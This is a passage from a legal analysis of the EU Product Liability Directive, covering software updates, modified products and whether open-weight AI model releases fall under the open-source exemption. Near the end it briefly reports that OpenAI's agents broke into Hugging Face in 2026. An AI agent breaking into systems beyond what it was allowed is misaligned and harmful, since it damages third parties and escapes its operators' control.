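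Recital 51 nevertheless states that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner finds this baffling because he thinks liability for a missing update amounts to an implied duty to supply it. Liability does create an incentive to supply updates, but, as Wagner also notes, nobody can use the Directive to demand one. If an owner learns that her heater is unsafe before it causes damage, she must rely on her contract or other laws. Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves the duty to provide security updates to that Act.

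The Directive sets no period for which a manufacturer must keep a product safe. The ten-year limit on claims applies, and minor updates do not restart it. It is unclear whether the heater maker could end its responsibility sooner by shutting down its update servers. Under Article 7, courts assess a product's safety at the time it left the manufacturer's control, so flaws already known by then would still count. A court might also find the heater defective if its maker stopped security updates well before the end of the heater's expected lifespan.

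### Attackers and careless owners

If an attacker uses an unpatched flaw in the library to switch off the heater's temperature limit, the heater maker still owes the full 40,000 euros, provided the owner shows that the heater was defective. Article 13(1) does not allow a court to reduce the maker's liability because someone else contributed to the damage, even if that person committed a crime. A successful attack does not prove a defect by itself, because the public cannot expect a heater to withstand every possible attack.

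Under Article 13(2), a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the owner negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the fire. This gives the heater maker a reason to install updates automatically or to keep records of the warnings it sends.

### Changing a product and supplying it again

Someone who changes another company's product can become its manufacturer under Article 8(2) if the change is substantial and made outside the original manufacturer's control, and that person then makes the product available on the market or puts it into service.

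Whether a change to a product is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Recital 39 is looser, since it treats a change in the risk profile alone as substantial, but the article's wording should prevail.

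For example, a business might buy used heaters, install open-source software that lets them run much hotter, and resell them. It would be liable as the manufacturer of the modified heaters, and a new ten-year period would begin when it resold them. If a fire started in the original wiring, the business could avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect related to a part that its modification did not affect. The original manufacturer could still be liable for the wiring.

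An owner who makes the same change for her own home does not become a manufacturer, because she does not supply the heater to anyone or use it commercially. A hotel that modifies the heaters in its guest rooms might become one. Ordinary repairs do not make the person who carries them out a manufacturer.

When a company modifies a volunteer's library and sells the result, the company is the manufacturer of the software it sells, because the volunteer never placed the library on the market. Article 8(2) is not needed to establish this.

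### Should integrators bear the risk?

Wagner defends the Directive on the principle that whoever controls a risk should be liable for it. Manufacturers decide how safe a product will be, and they will make better decisions if they have to pay for the accidents. An integrator can inspect and test an open-source library, replace it, or add a mechanical safeguard in case it fails, while the volunteers who wrote it may not know that the heater exists. Article 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when integrating components, including non-commercial open-source software, and to report the vulnerabilities they find.

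An older argument for holding manufacturers liable is that they can insure against the harm from defective products and spread the cost over all their customers. Wagner traces it to Roger Traynor, a California judge who made it in 1944. If one heater in 20,000 caused a 40,000-euro fire, the damage would come to two euros per heater. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) also relies on insurance, and adds that the manufacturer can sue whoever wrote the faulty code. If exempt volunteers wrote it, the manufacturer usually has only the insurance.

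Integrators can object that they have to pay for mistakes in code they did not write and that they cannot pass the cost back. Bauer and Sisto argue in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* that, under the Commission's 2022 proposal, insurers may be unable to tell which company in a software supply chain carries the greatest risk, and that software used together with open-source code is especially hard to assess. They cite a rough Commission estimate that liability premiums would rise by 25% on average, although this covers several changes in the law, not just open-source components. In Germany, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, also pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers.

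Bauer and Sisto also complain that developers often cannot control how others integrate their software. This is a reason to protect developers and, if anything, to make integrators liable. Their point about insurance is more serious for integrators, because one flaw in a popular library could make many manufacturers' products defective at once.

The burden is heaviest for small integrators. Article 12(2) protects small companies that supply software components, but a start-up with five employees that builds heaters around a free library bears the whole loss if a defect in the library causes a house fire. Still, the start-up chose the library and saved money by using it. If it were not liable, the loss would fall on the homeowner, who had no say in the choice.

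## What the exemption means for those who release open-weight AI models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by 2025 the repository Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that users were increasingly publishing their own altered versions. The Directive mentions AI systems but not models or weights. Whether the exemption protects someone who releases a model depends on whether weights are software, whether the release is free and open-source, and whether the supply is commercial.

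### Are weights software?

A developer could argue that model weights alone are not a product under the Directive. Recital 13 lists AI systems as examples of software and refers to the AI Act, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system (recital 97). A file of weights also does nothing until another program loads and runs it, so the developer could compare it to the "mere source code" that recital 13 of the Directive excludes. The developer could also cite the Directive's recital 16, under which digital files as such are not products. Digital manufacturing files count as products only because Article 4(1) lists them, and it does not list weights.

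Wagner would limit the exclusion to what the Commission's 2022 proposal called "pure information", such as the medical advice in an e-book. He argues that it cannot apply to publicly distributed software, because all software runs on source code. People do not read model weights for advice, and any harm the weights cause occurs when a computer runs them. Recital 13 describes the danger of software in the same way.

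The European Law Institute gives the example of a horseradish poultice recipe that says to leave the poultice on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only displays another user's recipe is passing on information, like a newspaper. If the platform's AI system generates the recipe, the system's functioning has caused the injury, and the platform is liable as the system's manufacturer. Wagner seems to draw the line elsewhere, because he counts wrong advice from a mushroom app as information. His view suits an app that reproduces a printed guide, but not one that assesses the user's photograph. The Institute treats a similar app, which checks pictures of skin for cancer, as a product.

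The Institute's paper does not discuss model weights, but its reasoning supports treating them as software, at least if the release includes the code needed to run them. This is an inference that the Court of Justice would have to confirm.

Whether model weights count as software matters less once a company builds the model into a product, because a component can be any intangible item and the company is liable for the whole product. A releaser who argues that weights are information, not software, also loses the exemption, which covers only software, and might still face a claim as the manufacturer of a component.

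### Is the release free and open-source?

Recital 14 requires openly shared source code and the freedom to use, study, change and redistribute it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared*, legislators deliberately added the words "openly shared" to the similar definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, and this requirement goes beyond the organisation's own long-standing definition of open source. Weights on a public download page are openly shared, but it is unclear what counts as a model's source code.

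If source code means the form in which developers change a program, weights come close, because fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) starts from them. But developers also produce weights from training code and data, much as they compile a program from source code. Without the training code and data, nobody can fully study why the model behaves as it does.

Two definitions written for AI differ on what the developer of an open model must publish. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal, presents the AI Act's wording on open models alongside the Directive's. The AI Act requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code or data. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the code used to train and run the model, and a description of the training data detailed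 enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always require the data itself.

A court would probably give more weight to the AI Act, because it is EU law and the Directive refers to it. Someone who releases a model could then withhold its training data and still qualify for the exemption. An injured person could object that the AI Act only relieves developers of open models of some regulatory duties, while the Directive's exemption removes a right to compensation. They could also argue that courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly.

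Open-weight models are released under different licences, some of which probably do not meet recital 14's licence condition. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in 2025, and a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus under Apache 2.0. Both licences meet the condition because they allow anyone to use the material for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 4 almost certainly fails it. That licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and it withholds rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Mistral's research licence probably also fails the condition because it bans commercial use.

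"Responsible AI" licences, which are open to everyone but forbid certain uses, such as giving medical advice, are harder to classify. Read literally, recital 14 allows no such bans. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models accept narrow, proportionate safety restrictions under the AI Act, and a court could do the same under the Directive. Otherwise, developers might have to permit dangerous uses to keep the exemption.

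As with other software, someone who releases a model non-commercially is not liable just because its licence does not qualify as free and open-source. Whether a model is supplied commercially will therefore decide more cases than its licence will.

### Is the supply commercial?

The Directive's general test of commercial activity applies to models as well, but it leaves much to inference.

| Release | What the text settles | What is inference |
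|---|---|---|
| A university or non-profit publishes weights | Its supply is in principle not business-related | The release is exempt even if a company donated computing power |
| A company gives weights away and sells hosted access | The hosted access is a commercial supply | The free weights are probably commercial too |
| A company gives weights away to promote its brand | A free supply can be commercial | The release is probably commercial if promotion is its main purpose |
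| An individual publishes a fine-tuned version | Uploading it is not a supply on the market unless she does so commercially | It is exempt if she sells nothing connected with it and its licence qualifies |

A university that releases a model's weights and also runs a public chatbot supplies the two separately, so the exemption for the weights does not determine whether the chatbot is exempt. The chatbot is a commercial product if the university charges for access to it.

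The AI Act also offers guidance for the company that sells hosted access. Under recital 103, open components lose the Act's exceptions if their provider monetises them through related services, including through a software platform. The company could cite the Commission's more lenient view of free "community versions" under the Cyber Resilience Act. But releasing the weights for free promotes its paid service, which runs the same model, so the company would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

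A release that promotes a brand resembles the sponsoring campaign in recital 26. A company that publishes a small model alongside a scientific paper has a better case for the exemption, because recital 14 is meant to protect research. Most companies will have both promotional and research motives, and the Directive does not specify which should prevail.

If the individual fine-tunes a Llama model, Meta's restrictions also apply to her version, so it is probably not free and open-source. That alone does not make her liable, but if she uses the model to attract paying clients, a claimant could argue that it is part of her business.

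### From a commercial release to a claim

Suppose an American company gives away a model's weights and sells hosted access to the model, and a court considers the free release commercial. A German company fine-tunes the weights for a medication app. The app tells a user to take ten times the correct dose, and she is seriously injured.

The German company is the easiest to sue because it is in the EU and is liable for the whole app, including the model. If it first supplied the app after 8 December 2026, the new rules apply to the app even if the model dates from 2025. The new rules may also apply to a claim against the American company, but that depends on whether a software product is the version or the individual copy, which is unresolved.

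The American company can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. But enforcing a judgment abroad may be slow and expensive, so the user may prefer to sue an importer. Article 4(12) defines an importer as anyone who places a product from a third country on the Union market. When people download weights directly from an American website, there may be no importer. The user could argue that the German company imported the model as a component, but that company is already liable for the app. A European cloud company that offers its customers the original model fits the definition better.

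An authorised representative in the EU is another possible defendant. The Directive's definition seems broad enough to include a representative appointed under the AI Act, which requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. However, the AI Act exempts open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, so most open-weight models that meet its open-source conditions will have no representative.

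The user might also seek compensation from the platform that hosts the weights, which may be a distributor under Article 8(3) if it supplies the model commercially. That provision applies when she cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, so the German company's presence would probably protect the platform in this example. If she had downloaded the model herself, she could ask the platform to name a responsible company in the EU or the distributor that supplied it. A platform that could name only the American developer might not satisfy the literal wording of Article 8(3), although it could argue that it only stores files and supplies nothing itself.

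Article 8(4) applies the same rule to online platforms on which consumers conclude contracts with traders, but only if an average consumer would believe the product comes from the platform or from someone under its control. Repositories usually display the uploader's name, so they will rarely meet this condition. A platform that runs the model for paying customers is more exposed to liability because it supplies software itself.

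Gomes writes that the Directive "applies fully" when open-weight models are distributed commercially or integrated into revenue-generating products. This is correct for commercial distribution but too broad for integration. If a university had released the model used in the medication app, the university would stay exempt under recital 15, and the injured user could sue only the German company under the Directive.

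### Fine-tuners as manufacturers

The German company is the manufacturer of its app, however much it changed the model. It is less clear whether someone who alters a commercial model and supplies the result as a model is also a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. They want the Directive to match the AI Act, so that a new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer.

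Their test for a substantial modification is based on both how much computing power was used and whether the change introduces or increases a risk. The risk criterion fits the Directive better, because the Directive's own test does not mention computing power. Gomes also points out that the most dangerous changes can require very little computing power.

Fine-tuners could use the Directive's wording to argue that they should not be treated as manufacturers under Article 8(2). The Directive's own test for substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and a developer that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them. Article 8(2) also excludes changes within the original manufacturer's control, which include changes it authorises. An open licence authorises everyone to change the model.

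If a court accepted the argument about control, the original developer could be liable for changes made by strangers, and Article 11(2) would prevent it from arguing in its defence that the defect arose later. This would conflict with Wagner's principle that liability follows control. A court is more likely to require that the developer consented to the particular change. In any case, a company that sells a fine-tuned model under its own name is a manufacturer under Article 4(10), whether or not Article 8(2) applies.

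### Proving who caused the defect

To succeed against the American company, the user must prove that the model itself was defective and made the app defective. The European Law Institute suggests that a claimant need not examine the code or compare it with a correct version, because a court can judge software by how it behaves. But the behaviour that injured the user came from a model that the German company had already changed.

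Hacker and Holweg describe a model's output as the joint result of the original developer's work and later customisation. They recommend keeping the original version so testers can compare it with the customised one. If the customised model gives a wrong dose and the original gives the correct one under the same conditions, the error probably comes from the fine-tuning. Open weights make this comparison easier because the user's expert can download and test the original without a court order.

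The comparison will not always be conclusive. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question and the model's settings, so one correct answer proves little. If the original also gives the wrong dose, the American company can argue that the public is not entitled to expect reliable medical advice from a general-purpose model. National courts will have to decide how much error the public must accept from such a model.

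If the evidence remains too complex, the presumption in Article 10(4) may help the user, but she must still show that a defect in the original model is likely. The Institute notes that national law determines what happens when either of two causes could have produced the damage, and that the rules differ considerably between countries. National law also determines whether the user's own decision to follow the app's advice affects the causal link.

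### Copies that the releaser cannot update

The later-defect defence in Article 11(1)(c) protects the American company if the German company's fine-tuning introduced the dosing error. Downloaded weights stay the same until someone changes them, so the American company can compare files to show what it released. The defence fails if the model learned the error in its original training, even if nobody noticed for years.

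The company cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, within its control. It can correct its hosted model for all customers at once, but it cannot change copies on other people's computers. A claimant could argue that the company still has control because it could publish a corrected version for download. The company could rely on recital 51, which excludes liability for missing updates when the manufacturer cannot control their supply or installation.

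A court could reconcile these provisions by asking whether the company published a correction. If it did not, it might be liable for the missing update, since it could have supplied one. If it did, it should not be liable merely because the German company ignored the correction. The German company would still be liable for its app, which it can update itself.

### Protecting research or leaving victims uncompensated

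Recital 14 says the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. Gomes adds that countries without the computing power to train large models depend on open weights to develop their own AI capacity. If a university had to insure against every use of a model it gave away, it might stop publishing models.

The exemption can leave injured people with nobody who has to compensate them. Someone who runs an exempt model at home and is hurt by following its dangerous advice has no integrator to sue. If a start-up builds the model into an app and then goes bankrupt, its injured users are in much the same position. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the most widely used open-weight models come from companies whose releases are likely to be commercial and so not exempt. Making individual volunteers liable would also do little for victims, since few volunteers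 could pay for a serious injury.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. Wagner explains that it would have given claimants access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation under national law, without creating new grounds for claims. He saw no urgent need for it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

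The European Parliament debated the issue again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments. He pointed to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive as laws that already cover some aspects of liability.

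Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, had discussed the gap with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) a few days earlier. According to Soares, Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. His argument is strongest for claims outside the Product Liability Directive, where the Directive's presumptions do not apply.

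Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes. The Product Liability Directive already applies the same principle to commercial AI software that causes injury or property damage. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development, when a model may not yet be on the market or in service. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the Directive even if the agents had been on the market, because it is a company.

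People harmed by an exempt model can still bring fault-based claims under national law, which Article 2(4) does not affect. They would have to prove, for example, that the releaser knew of a dangerous flaw and carelessly published the model without a warning. The European Law Institute notes that breaching the AI Act may also support a negligence claim. But the EU has no common rules for such claims, so the chances of compensation for harm from the same model may differ between member states.
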